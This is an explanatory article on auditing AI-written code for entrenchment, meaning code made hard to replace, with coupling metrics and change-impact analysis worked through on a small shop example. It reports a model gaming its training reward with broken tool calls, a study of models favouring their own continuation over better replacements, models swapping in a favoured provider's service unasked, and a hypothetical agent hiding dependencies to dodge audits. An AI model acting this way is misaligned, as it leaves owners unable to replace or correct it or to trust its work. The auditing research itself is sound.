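# Detecting whether AI-written code resists replacement

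## What it means for code to resist replacement

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and tests computer code over many steps with little human direction. Current examples include GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes how open-source projects now review and accept many agent contributions like anyone else's. At some companies, agents write most of the code. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has its own AI write over 90 per cent of its code, according to a remark by its finance chief that TechRadar's *Are we vibe coding our way to a new legacy crisis?* repeated in August 2026. The owners of such software will eventually want to replace parts of it that have become slow or unsafe, or that something better could replace. Code resists replacement when getting rid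 of it takes more effort than it should. The hard part is defining how much effort it should take.

### Modules, interfaces and dependencies

Programmers divide software into modules, which are units of code that someone could replace as a whole. A module can be a file, a class (a bundle of data with the operations on it), a package, or a service that runs on its own. A module's interface is everything its users rely on when they call it, including the calls they can make, the formats of the data exchanged, and the behaviour they have come to expect. A module depends on the modules it uses, and this dependency has a direction. If file 1 calls a function in file 2, a change to file 2 may break file 1, but a change to file 1 won't affect file 2 unless file 2 also calls file 1.

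*Vibe Coding, QWERTY, and US Healthcare* (Bingmann, 2026), a programmer's essay on working with agents, compares a good interface to a recipe that works with any brand of flour. Code is seldom that flexible. In Bingmann's smallest example, if a function that takes two numbers is changed to require a third, all the code that calls it has to change too.

Take the software behind a small online shop. It has eight modules.

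| Module | Job | Modules it uses |
|---|---|---|
| web | shows pages to customers | orders, invoices |
| orders | records what customers buy | rates, store |
| invoices | writes bills | rates, store |
| refunds | pays money back | rates, orders |
| reports | adds up sales for the owner | rates, store |
| rates | converts prices between currencies | config; in the agent's version, also orders |
| store | saves and fetches data | config |
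| config | holds the settings | none |

A coding agent wrote `rates`. For comparison, a person or an independent agent wrote another implementation of the same function, called the baseline. The baseline uses only `config`.

Both versions calculate what an amount is worth today in a given currency. The baseline looks up the day's exchange rate in a file that `config` points to. The agent's version first checks `orders` for a sale in that currency today and, if there is one, reuses its rate. This adds only one dependency, but it creates a loop, because `orders` already depends on `rates` and `rates` now depends on `orders`. As a result, nobody can test either one without the other or a stand-in for it.

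### Why an agent might write such code

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and a score, called the reward, strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. For fixing reported bugs, the usual reward is whether the software's tests pass, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends it wherever tests exist. Passing tests shows that code works now but is weak evidence that it will hold up, so a developer might also reward the agent when its code is still in place weeks or months later, on the theory that people keep sound work. But people also keep code that is too difficult to remove, so rewarding survival can also train the agent to write code that is hard to replace.

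Something near this reward is already in use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind Cursor turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and ships an improved version as often as every five hours. It lists a 2.28% rise in a measure called "Agent edit persists in codebase" among the gains. It presents persistence as the outcome of a comparison test and does not call it the reward, though part of the reward does come from the edits the model makes. Composer also usually gets its feedback within an hour, which offers a protection that a six-month delay would not, because little other code can come to depend on an edit in that time.

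The same account includes two cases of Composer gaming its reward. Training discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by sending broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Neither behavior involves entrenchment, but both show how readily a model learns to exploit loopholes that nobody intended.

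Jackson and colleagues answer this worry by arguing that real users are hard to fool, and that a higher score means a better model if the reward captures what users want. Survival seems to consistently fail that condition.

Users leave code in place because they like it or because removing it is too much trouble, and a count of surviving lines does not show which reason applies.

Older evidence suggests that the second reason matters. *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2007) followed one commercial product through six major releases over about 15 years. It found that tightly coupled files, those with many dependencies to and from other files, were "harder to kill". Between the second and third releases, 60% of all files survived, but only one of the 24 files with few direct or indirect ties did. Between the third and fourth, about 10%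 of all files disappeared, but only four of the 357 highly connected ones did. This single-product study did not look at AI or at rewards for survival. It also cannot show how many of the connected files stayed because they were hard to remove and how many because the product still needed them. In either case, a survival reward in that codebase would have favored tightly coupled files over loosely coupled ones.

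### Replacement cost and entrenchment

A module's replacement effort, *R*, is the work needed to replace its implementation with a different one while the system keeps doing what its users need. *R* is the sum of five parts. The hours below are invented to show the calculation for the shop's two versions of rates.

| Part of *R* | What it involves | Agent's rates | Baseline rates |
|---|---|---|---|
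| Writing the new code | building the newcomer | 8 | 8 |
| Recovering undocumented behaviour | finding out what the old module does that no document mentions and other code relies on | 9 | 2 |
| Editing callers | changing the modules that use the old one | 3 | 1 |
| Migrating data | converting stored data into a form the newcomer can read | 0 | 0 |
| Testing | checking that the whole system still works | 10 | 5 |
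| Total | | 30 | 16 |

The excess replacement cost is the difference between the totals:

*E* = *R*(audited module) − *R*(baseline in the same role)

The second term is the time it would take to *replace* the baseline if the shop had been using it, not the time it took to write it. Here *E* is 30 − 16 = 14 hours. The time to write the new code cancels out because that code has to do the same job whichever version it replaces. The 14 hours come from the loop, because someone has to find out whether invoices or refunds rely on reusing an earlier sale's rate, remove the code in orders that supported the lookup, and test the two modules together.

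Entrenchment is excess replacement effort that the module's function does not require, whether or not anyone intended it. If both versions do the same job, all of *E* is entrenchment. But suppose the shop's accountant had asked for every sale on a given day to use one exchange rate, and only the agent's version does this. Then the lookup in orders may be a reasonable way to do it, and some of the 14 hours is needed for the feature. The auditor would need a baseline with the same feature. *E* can also be negative, when the agent's module is easier to replace than the baseline. A badly tangled baseline will make *E* too small.

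The international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC 25010:2023, whose text the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) reproduces, defines "replaceability" as the "capability of a product to replace another specified product for the same purpose". A new accounting program has high replaceability if it can take over from the old one. The term therefore mainly describes a new product's ability to replace an existing one, whereas entrenchment is about how hard the existing one is to replace. A note to the definition makes this distinction less clear by adding that replaceability reduces lock-in, since other products can then take the place of the present one, for example through standardised file formats.

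The standard's term also applies to whole products. For a component inside a product, arc42, a project that publishes guidance for software architects, uses "interchangeability". Its strict definition requires that the component can be swapped without modifying the rest of the system or losing any function, which is much closer to what an auditor of rates wants to know. The standard's own nearest term is modularity, a product's capability to keep changes to one component from affecting others. None of these definitions includes a baseline, though, and without one a module that does an important job looks worse than one that does a trivial job.

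### Long life, centrality and poor quality

Old code can still be easy to replace. A library that calculates dates can go unchanged for ten years because the calendar has not changed. If its users call only a handful of documented functions, a rival library with the same functions could replace it in an afternoon. Age is also hard to measure. Rahman and colleagues found that the choice of statistical method partly determined whether code from the agent Devin appeared to change sooner than human code.

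The database layer is the opposite case. In the shop this is store, and replacing it means retesting everything that saves data and perhaps converting years of records. *R* is very large. Yet any other database layer in the same position would cost about as much to replace, so *E* is near zero. Code like this is central: much of the system depends on it because of the function it performs. Bingmann separates "leaf nodes", which a team can throw away and rewrite without much effect on the rest, from "inner nodes", on which many other modules depend. An agent with the job of writing inner nodes will produce code that is expensive to replace without having done anything wrong. The shop's rates module is fairly central in either version, since four modules use it, and the cost of checking those four belongs to currency conversion and not to the agent. (A central module can be entrenched as well.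 The loop with orders comes on top of the four users.)

Bad code doesn't necessarily resist replacement. A script that copies last month's sales into a spreadsheet might have 600 lines, no tests and meaningless names, but if no other code calls it, someone can delete it when it breaks and write another. Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, makes a related point in *Technical Debt*: code that is very hard to change does no harm until somebody has to change it, so ugly but stable areas can stay as they are. Messiness does affect *R* in one way, because unreadable code makes it slower to recover what the old module did. But well-written code can resist replacement too, and the agent's version of rates could be beautifully written and still sit in its loop.

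### Accident, habit and intent

Code also becomes entrenched by accident. O'Reilly's *Building AI-Resistant Technical Debt* describes a novice who, three months after writing their first line of code, had an AI-assisted project in which any change meant editing dozens of files. Early mistakes had become fixed in the design. Nothing in the story suggests that the AI was protecting its work.

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 15 models wrote programs and then extended their own code, over 36 problems with 196 steps in all. At each step the agent received only the new requirements and the code it had left behind. One problem asks for a code-search tool that first handles only Python, then adds more languages at the second and fifth steps. An agent that builds assumptions about particular languages into its first version will need a series of rewrites later. "Structural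 erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most convoluted functions, rose in 77% of runs. The agents' code was twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source Python projects.

This test did not reward agents for writing code that lasted. They were told to solve the problem and never saw the quality scores. Prompts that asked for better code lowered the initial erosion but did not slow its growth, so a module that stays tangled after its owner has asked for clean code is not a sign of motive either. Erosion is related to how hard code is to replace, but the two are not the same, since a module with one huge function behind a clean interface is still easy to swap. The finding that still applies to replacement is that agents' code deteriorates without any incentive to make it last.

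Structure alone therefore cannot show intent. The line in `rates` that calls `orders` would look the same whether the agent wrote it to make `rates` harder to remove, to save a lookup, or because a user asked for it in a conversation that nobody kept. Training under a survival reward may also strengthen a habit of reaching into other modules without the model ever reasoning about survival. An auditor could not distinguish that habit from a plan or from sloppiness by reading the code.

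Evidence about intent has to come from another source, perhaps records of the agent's reasoning or an experiment that changes the incentive and holds the task fixed. The definition of entrenchment leaves intent out for the same reason, and because the 14 hours fall on the shop's owner in every case.

### Whether it has happened

As of December 2026, no known public report documents a coding agent making its own code hard to replace so that the code would last. No known study has tested audit methods on code that an agent was shown to have entrenched. The evidence for those methods comes from research on ordinary software.

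The nearest finding concerns arguments, not code. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios, each with test scores for an AI system in use and for a replacement that did better on average. Every model judged each scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the system in use when it played that system, but switching when it played the replacement, so a consistent judge would score zero. Most of the 23 models scored above 40%, and scores ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

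When playing the system in use, biased models raised switching costs and operational risks that the scenario had not mentioned, but when playing the replacement they dismissed the same costs as negligible. Some caution about switching is reasonable, and a neutral judge also often preferred the old system when the improvement was small. But the models' answers tracked the judge's when they played the replacement, while the most biased models agreed with the judge only weakly or not at all when they played the system in use.

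The study used stylised scenarios and did not examine whether such models write code that is harder to remove, and newer models have since come out. It does suggest that an auditor estimating how much work it would take to replace rates should not take the figure from the agent that wrote it.

*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports another behaviour that is close to resisting replacement but not the same. The seven models tested, all now old, sometimes replaced the outside service in a user's code with one from a provider they favoured, without being asked. The study was prompted by a case in which one of the researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool, and the model rewrote it around Google's paid speech service. That creates a dependency the user did not want and may make a later change harder. However,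 it is the provider that benefits, and the study did not test whether the rewritten code lasted any longer.

News coverage of problems with coding agents has mostly been about breakage. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had at first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents. It also reported that a December outage followed changes made by Amazon's own coding tool, though Amazon attributed the outage to user error. Companies notice outages but rarely work out how hard it would be to replace a module that runs well, so the lack of reported cases of code resisting replacement is weak evidence that there are none.

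## Coupling and cohesion metrics

Dependencies between modules are the easiest evidence for an auditor to collect, because a tool can read them from the source code without running the system or asking the agent that wrote it for an opinion. Most measures built on them describe either coupling, the degree to which modules depend on one another, or cohesion, the degree to which the parts of one module serve a single purpose. Designers generally want low coupling and high cohesion. Both can be counted for the shop, but it is harder to say what the counts mean for someone who wants to replace `rates`.

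### From a dependency graph to a matrix

A dependency graph has a dot for each module and an arrow from each module to every module it uses. The shop's graph has 12 arrows with the baseline `rates` and 13 with the agent's. A design structure matrix is the same graph written as a square table, with one row and one column per module. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if module *i* uses module *j*, and 0 otherwise. Engineers also use these matrices for organisations and work processes. According to *Recovery of Architecture Module Views using an Optimized Algorithm* (2017), Sullivan and colleagues first applied them to software, to put a value on modularity.

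The matrix makes indirect dependence easy to calculate. Call it *M*. In the agent's version, `invoices` uses `rates` and `rates` uses `orders`, so a change to `orders` can now spoil an invoice even though `invoices` never calls it. Multiplying *M* by itself finds this route:

*M*²(invoices, orders) = the sum, over every module *k*, of *M*(invoices, *k*) × *M*(*k*, orders)

Every term is 0 except the one where *k* is `rates`, which is 1 × 1, so the entry is 1, the number of two-step routes from `invoices` to `orders`. *M*³ counts the three-step routes, and so on. The auditor adds *M*⁰ through *M*⁷ and changes every non-zero total to 1. The sum stops at *M*⁷ because no shortest route among eight modules takes more than seven steps. *M*⁰ has 1s only on the diagonal, so including it makes each module count as depending on itself. The result is the transitive closure of the graph, which MacCormack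 and colleagues call the visibility matrix.

This table shows the closure for the agent's version. Each filled cell gives the number of steps in the shortest route from the row's module to the column's. The bold cells would be empty in the baseline's table.

| | web | orders | invoices | refunds | reports | rates | store | config | Reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| web | 0 | 1 | 1 | | | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
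| orders | | 0 | | | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| invoices | | **2** | 0 | | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| refunds | | 1 | | 0 | | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| reports | | **2** | | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| rates | | **1** | | | | 0 | **2** | 1 | 4 |
| store | | | | | | | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| config | | | | | | | | 0 | 1 |
| Reached by | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 32 |

Propagation cost is the share of cells that are filled. It is 32/64, or 50%, with the agent's `rates` and 28/64, or 43.75%, with the baseline. The one call that the agent added created four more dependent pairs in the shop.

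MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, used matrices like this one to compare the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser. The first version of Mozilla was less modular than Linux, but a deliberate redesign made it more modular than Linux. A program's purpose therefore doesn't fully determine how interdependent its code has to be, so it makes sense to ask whether a given dependency was avoidable.

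### Fan-in, instability and cycles

Direct fan-in is the number of modules that use a module, and direct fan-out is the number it uses. Four modules use `rates` directly in both versions. Counting indirect users and `rates` itself gives six in both. Fan-in therefore shows that `rates` is central but doesn't distinguish the two versions.

The agent's extra call raises the fan-in of `orders`, rather than that of the module under audit. The number of modules that reach `orders`, counting itself, rises from three in the baseline to six in the agent's version. This makes `orders` riskier to change, but an auditor who looked only at the users of the module under audit would miss it.

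Robert C. Martin, a writer on software design, combined the two direct counts into an instability ratio:

*I* = *Ce* / (*Ca* + *Ce*)

Here *Ce* is fan-out and *Ca* is fan-in. A module that others use but that uses nothing itself scores 0, and one that uses others but has no users scores 1. A "stable" module in this sense has many reasons not to change. The baseline `rates` scores 1/5 = 0.20 and the agent's scores 2/6 = 0.33. By this ratio the agent's version looks slightly easier to change than the baseline, because its additional dependency is outgoing. Anyone who treated the most stable modules as the most entrenched would therefore wrongly suspect the baseline.

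The ratio is more useful for comparing the two modules joined by a dependency. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) searches Java projects for "unstable dependencies", in which a package depends on one less stable than itself. The agent's version of the shop has one such dependency, from `rates` to `orders`. `orders` has three users and uses two modules, so it scores 2/5 = 0.40, which makes it less stable than `rates`, at 0.33. Every other dependency in either version is on a more stable module.

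A dependency cycle is a loop of modules that all depend on one another, directly or indirectly. The matrix shows one wherever the cells for (*i*, *j*) and (*j*, *i*) are both filled. The agent's version has one cycle, between `rates` and `orders`. This is the avoidable part of its coupling, since the baseline converts currencies without it. Cycles alone prove little because they are common. The 151 Java repositories that Larsen and Moghaddam measured averaged about 45,000 lines and 333 cyclic dependencies each. Reporting every cycle as suspicious would give the owner too many reports to review, so it is more useful to check whether a baseline implementation needs the same cycle.

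It also matters that the auditor looks at single modules and not just at the average for the system. In a system of 1,000 modules, the four pairs that the agent's call adds in the shop would be four in a million. Nayebi, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *A Longitudinal Study of Identifying and Paying Down Architectural Debt*, give a real example. They followed Brightsquid, a company that makes secure messaging software for doctors and dentists, through a large clean-up of its code in early 2018. The number of files fell from 1,713 to 711 and cycles between packages fell from 34 to 19. Before the clean-up, 106 other files used or were used by the file `User.java`; afterwards 35 were. The average time to fix a bug dropped from 10.7 days to 7.3. Propagation cost was 6% before and 6% after. (The company changed features at the same time, so the clean-up can't take all the credit for the faster fixes.)

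System size also distorts propagation cost. MacCormack and colleagues report mean visibility figures for their commercial product that imply a propagation cost of about 12% in its third release and 7% in its fifth. The group of files with high indirect fan-in and fan-out grew only from 357 to 370 between those releases, but the percentage fell because the whole product grew from 1,407 files to 2,434. Comparing propagation costs is only fair when the systems are about the same size, as the two versions of the shop are.

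### Cohesion

Cohesion is how closely the parts within a module are related. A common measure for classes is LCOM, or "lack of cohesion in methods". A class has fields, which hold its data, and methods, which operate on that data. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) uses a version of LCOM that runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of methods that do not use a given field, averaged over all the fields. A high score means the methods mostly work on different data, which suggests the class is doing several jobs.

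Suppose the baseline `rates` is a class with three methods. One loads the day's file, one converts an amount, and one lists the available currencies. The agent's version adds a field that holds a link to `orders` and a fourth method that looks for an earlier sale in `orders`.

| Field | Baseline: methods that do not use it | Agent's: methods that do not use it |
|---|---|---|
| table of today's rates | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
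| location of the rates file | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| link to `orders` | no such field | 3 of 4 |
| LCOM | (0 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.33 | (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.58 |

The rise from 0.33 to 0.58 reflects that the agent's class both converts currencies and searches past sales, and whoever replaces it has to deal with both. But the score can fall without removing the dependency on `orders`. If the new method opened its own link to `orders` each time it ran, the class would not need the third field, and LCOM would drop to (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.50.

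*Architectural Degradation* (Ahmad, Su and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 publications on how software designs decay and identifies 357 metrics, including 48 for dependency and modularity, 34 for coupling and 13 for cohesion. The totals are approximate because language models did much of the extraction and people checked only samples. With about 95 metrics in these three groups, an auditor who tries enough of them will find one that makes any module look bad. Choosing a few in advance and calculating the same ones for the baseline is a sensible precaution.

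### Does coupling predict survival?

The most direct evidence that coupling is related to removal is the 2007 study of "harder to kill" files by MacCormack and colleagues. The vendor of the software they studied supplied the source code of all six releases, which grew from 156 files to 2,756. The researchers used a commercial tool to extract the function calls between files and built a matrix for each release. Five of the releases had a successor, which gave 6,138 observations of whether a file survived into the next release. Files that lasted through several releases were counted more than once.

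They labelled a file's indirect fan-in or indirect fan-out "high" if it was above half the highest value that any file had on that measure in that release. Then they fitted a logistic regression, a model that predicts the odds of an outcome, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Written out, the pooled model is:

ln(odds of survival) = a constant for the release + 1.74 (if only fan-in is high) + 0.71 (if only fan-out is high) + 1.72 (if both are high) + 0.24 × direct fan-in + 0.39 × direct fan-out

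The direct counts enter the model as logarithms, with whatever the indirect measures already explain removed. All five coefficients are statistically significant. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives its multiplier on the odds of survival. Other things equal, a file with only high indirect fan-in had about 5.7 times the odds of survival of a file in the same release with neither high fan-in nor high fan-out. The multiplier is about 2.0 for high fan-out alone and about 5.6 for both, so high fan-out adds nothing once fan-in is high.

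Odds ratios make differences in survival sound larger than they are. The next table compares the model's predictions with the observed survival rates.

| Release | Files | All files that survived | Low on both: observed | Low on both: predicted | High on both: observed | High on both: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 156 | 74.4% | 30.0% | 42.1% | 80.5% | 80.0% |
| 2nd | 284 | 59.9% | 4.2% | 28.1% | 78.3% | 68.6% |
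| 3rd | 1,407 | 89.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 98.9% | 97.0% |
| 4th | 1,857 | 69.8% | 62.7% | 60.6% | 82.3% | 89.6% |
| 5th | 2,434 | 95.7% | 94.1% | 94.4% | 97.8% | 98.9% |

The 4.2% in the second row represents one survivor among 24 loosely coupled files and is the least typical figure in the table. The model predicted that about 28% of such files would survive, and most did in later releases, where the low-coupling group contains hundreds of files. The survival gap between loosely and tightly coupled files widened whenever the vendor discarded many files. When it kept nearly all of them, as after the fifth release, survival rates hardly differed, though the predicted chance of disappearing was still five times higher for loosely coupled files (5.6% against 1.1%).

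MacCormack and colleagues attribute the larger effect of fan-in to the difficulty of changing a file when others depend on it and may break, whereas a file that only depends on others can be removed without breaking them. After the second release, 10 of the 14 files with only high fan-in survived, compared with 11 of the 57 with only high fan-out. The difference was smaller later on, and after the third release the two groups survived at about the same rate. The whole model, including the release constants, accounts for only 16% to 19% of the variation in survival.

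All this is good enough reason to treat high fan-in as a warning sign. It tells an auditor which modules are likely to stay put, and so where a mistake would be hardest to undo. But the regression cannot separate useful modules from entrenched ones, as the shop shows. Applying the study's cut-offs there, the baseline `rates` has high fan-in only and the agent's `rates` is high on both, so their coefficients are 1.74 and 1.72. The model would give the two versions practically the same odds. (It would put `orders` in a different group, from high fan-out only to high on both, with 2.7 times the odds. These figures come from another product and predict nothing about a real shop, but they show where the effect of the loop would turn up.)

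The researchers considered the objection that coupled files may survive because they are more important. They agreed that such files usually are, but argued that designers ought then to replace them more often, to take advantage of better technology, so the low turnover must mainly reflect difficulty. That's plausible, but the data don't test it. Designers can also improve an important file by editing it in place. The study did not look at changes inside files, so a central file that programmers had completely rewritten under its old name would presumably count as a survivor. But for the owner of `rates`, a complete rewrite behind the same interface is a successful replacement.

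The study lacks a second implementation of the same function. MacCormack and colleagues list as future work the question of how much designs vary between products that do similar things. They also counted only function calls as dependencies. They report that similar analyses of other software gave similar results of varying strength.

Two of their other findings matter for the timing of an audit. New files were much less coupled than old ones. In the last release, 6 of the 426 new files had high indirect fan-in, compared with 406 of the 2,330 inherited files. A new agent-written module will therefore look easier to replace than older modules because little code depends on it yet, and a fair baseline has to consist of equally new modules. Coupled files also kept gaining dependencies that were unrelated to files being added or removed. The model estimated the chance of this in the last release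 at 52% for a highly visible file and under 2% for one with low visibility. A highly coupled module can therefore become harder to replace even while nobody is adding features to it. Over the product's life, however, programmers removed more of these unplanned dependencies (3,915) than they added (2,580).

Survival is also an indirect measure of cost. MacCormack and colleagues review an earlier analysis of 65 maintenance projects by Banker and colleagues, which found that projects cost more in systems with bigger procedures and more jumps out of them. That is closer to what an auditor wants because it concerns money, but it is the cost of changing code. Neither study measured what it would take to replace a module with a different implementation.

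### Coupling in code that agents write

On several of these measures agents' code looks better than people's, for reasons that should make an auditor uneasy.

Zhang and colleagues compared implementations of the board game Kalah. Postgraduate students in a course on maintainable software wrote 93 of them in 2021, before AI coding tools were widely available, and 57 in 2024. Three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each wrote up to 90 more for each of three prompts, which gave no design advice, broad advice or specific advice. Every project in the comparison passed the same 19 tests.

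Even with specific advice, the models generally wrote fewer classes than the students, and their projects had less total coupling. But they did this by merging parts of the game that could have been separate classes. Six classes follow naturally from the rules of Kalah, including board, player and pit. The median student project from 2021 had five of them, while the models' medians were two or three. The largest class held 31% of the code in the median 2021 project and between 41% and 52% in the models' projects. Two of the three models also wrote less cohesive classes than the students did.

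Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. With no design advice, its median project put the entire game into one class, with a total coupling of 4 and a perfect LCOM of 0. With specific advice, it wrote four classes, and total coupling rose to 12 and average LCOM to 0.16. Both metrics got worse even though the design improved. Even the four-class version's good cohesion score came partly from keeping data in temporary variables, which LCOM doesn't count, instead of in fields.

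The same trick works in the shop example. If the agent merged `orders` and `rates` into one module, the cycle would disappear and propagation cost would fall from 50% to 23/49, or about 47%. But the owner could no longer replace currency conversion without also replacing the code that records sales or carefully separating the two.

*ProgramBench* (2026), a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, found that the median high-scoring solution had three files where the original had 15. A file-level matrix can measure very little in a program with only three files. An auditor can instead build the matrix from functions, and check how much of the program each module contains before comparing any other number.

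Evidence from working projects is mixed. Larsen and Moghaddam compared 74 open-source Java repositories that had started using coding agents with 77 similar ones that showed no sign of using them, following each for 13 months. They counted four structural faults: cycles, unstable dependencies, hubs with high fan-in and high fan-out, and oversized packages. The total changed by 1.1%, which is indistinguishable from no change, while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. Faults per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%, and a company that tracked only that ratio would believe its design was improving. Unstable dependencies, the fault in the agent's `rates`, rose by 5.8%, but this could be chance because the researchers tested four faults. They cite an earlier study of 806 repositories that adopted Cursor, which found that the complexity of the code itself rose by 41%. It seems that agents can make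 individual functions worse without harming the connections between packages, at least in the first six months.

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, cite controlled research in which more capable models tended to write more bloated and more coupled code, even with detailed prompting. Their own study looked at the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, some of which forbid one part of the system to import another. An auditor can check the dependency graph against these rules. In 7,480 commits (saved sets of changes), those made with an agent's help broke a rule 0.29% of the time and the others 0.16%, but there were only 14 violations in total, too few to show a difference. Of the 184 rules, 33 were already broken when they were written, usually by older code, so a forbidden dependency found in an audit may predate the agent.

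None of these studies rewarded a model for writing code that lasted. They describe what agents do by default, which is the baseline an auditor would need to notice anything unusual.

### What import and call graphs miss

An import graph has an arrow wherever one file imports another, and a call graph has one wherever a function in one module calls a function in another. Both are built from the source code, so they can miss dependencies that don't appear in it.

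In the shop, `orders` saves each sale through `store`, and `reports` reads it back to add up the month. With the baseline, no chain of calls connects `reports` and `orders` in either direction. But if `orders` began saving amounts in cents instead of euros, the owner's totals would be wrong by a factor of 100. The two modules share a data format, which a call graph doesn't show. Configuration creates similar links. The exchange rate file that `config` points to must have the layout `rates` expects, so a replacement that reads a different layout will fail even if every caller stays the same.

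Modules can also be coupled by timing. For example, `reports` may give the right answer only when it runs after `rates` has loaded the new day's file, though that order appears in neither module. Some programs choose modules while running, by building a name such as "rates_" plus a country code and loading the module with that name. A tool that searches the code for imports misses these dependencies.

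The tools miss even ordinary dependencies. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten dependency checkers reported an average of 77% of the dependencies in test code. The closure can widen these gaps, because a missing arrow also removes every indirect route that depends on it. If a checker missed the call from `rates` to `orders`, it would also miss all four extra pairs and the cycle.

A project's change history and its runtime behaviour can each reveal some of the coupling that isn't visible in the source code. Nayebi and colleagues, for example, treated two files as having a hidden link if they had changed together at least twice but had no structural dependency. This method needs enough history for a pattern to form, which a module that an agent wrote last week doesn't have.

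The gap matters most if an agent has something to gain from it. Suppose the agent's `rates` read the saved sales directly from disk, at a location given in `config`, instead of calling `orders`. It would still reuse the rate from an earlier sale and break if `orders` changed the way it records one. Someone would still have to find out whether `invoices` or `refunds` relies on that behaviour before replacing `rates`, so much of the 14 excess hours of work would remain. But the matrix would match the baseline's in every cell, with 28 filled pairs, no cycle, a fan-in of 4 and a fan-out of 1. A developer who rewarded survival and tried to make that safe by penalising cycles would be training the agent to prefer this version.

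## Change-impact analysis

A `rates` module that reads past sales straight from disk produces a clean matrix, yet replacing it could still disrupt other parts of the shop. Programmers use change-impact analysis to try to find those parts in advance, mostly for small edits such as bug fixes. The intended edit is the seed, and the other code that has to change as a result is the impact set. An auditor can treat the replacement of a whole module as one large seed. The impact set then shows where time will be spent editing callers and testing.

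To estimate what replacing a module would affect, an auditor can read the code, record the program as it runs, look up which files changed together in the past, or remove the module from a test copy and see what fails.

### Precision and recall

Suppose the owner replaces the agent's original `rates`, the one that calls `orders`. Five modules reach it in the dependency graph, so the predicted impact is all five. Only two of them, `orders` and `invoices`, need edits, but so does a script outside the graph that sends the day's sales to the shop's accountant each night. The script is kept outside the shop's main code and never calls `rates`, but it reads the day's exchange rates from a cache file that the agent's `rates` writes.

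| Part of the system | Graph predicts an effect | Needs an edit |
|---|---|---|
| orders | yes | yes |
| invoices | yes | yes |
| refunds | yes | no |
| reports | yes | no |
| web | yes | no |
| export script | no | yes |

Precision is the share of the predictions that are right, and recall is the share of the truly affected parts that the prediction includes:

precision = 2/5 = 40%

recall = 2/3 = 67%

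Studies often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.50 here. A tool can always raise recall by predicting more, but this lowers precision.

A false alarm wastes the time it takes to read `refunds` and find nothing to change. A miss is usually worse, because the accountant keeps receiving files with old exchange rates after the new module is live.

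Misses also distort an estimate of entrenchment more than false alarms do. The same five modules reach the baseline, so the three false alarms would appear there too and mostly cancel out of *E*. But only the agent's version has the cache file, so overlooking the script makes that version seem easier to replace than it is.

Depending on the study, "affected" code can mean code that had to change, code that did change in the same commit, code that ran later, or code whose tests failed. A precision of 30% in one study is therefore not comparable with 30% in another.

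### Static reachability and slicing

Static reachability needs only the source code. It uses the transitive closure to find the module's direct and indirect users, which for `rates` are the five modules above. It finds every module that a change *could* affect through a recorded dependency, so it over-predicts for any module with many users. It also misses any effect through a dependency the graph doesn't record.

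Program slicing applies the same idea to single statements. The tool links two statements when one uses a value that the other computed, or controls whether the other runs. A forward slice contains every statement that a chosen value could influence, and a backward slice contains every statement that could have influenced it. The auditor would take a forward slice from the amount that `rates` returns. If `web` gets only a confirmation number from `orders` and a link to the finished bill from `invoices`, no converted amount reaches it. The slice then leaves out `web`, and precision rises to 2/4. Recall stays at 2/3 because the slice stops where `rates` writes the cache file. Slices can also grow large, since the tool has to allow for execution paths that never occur in practice.

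Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026), in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, tested a simple static tool on real bug fixes. They took 263 commits from 22 open-source Java projects and labelled 1,931 changed pieces of code by hand. Of these, 498 were seeds, 1,327 had changed because of a seed, and 106 were unrelated to the bug. The tool received the seeds and listed their direct callers and callees, with a precision of 15.8% and a recall of 23.5%.

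Those numbers are low partly because of the set-up. The tool did not follow indirect dependencies, which lowered its recall. It raised false alarms by listing the methods that a changed method calls, which rarely have to change with it. Some of the impacted code was also new, so a search of the old version could not find it. An auditor who uses full reachability should expect higher recall and even more false alarms.

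The correct impact set is also uncertain. When the three labellers worked separately on the same 100 commits, their lists of impacted code overlapped by only 51% on average. In 27 cases they unknowingly labelled the same changes twice, under different commits, and the labels matched completely in 18. Stengg and colleagues settled disagreements by discussion and majority vote, but an auditor working alone would not have that check. Two careful people could easily produce different impact sets for `rates`.

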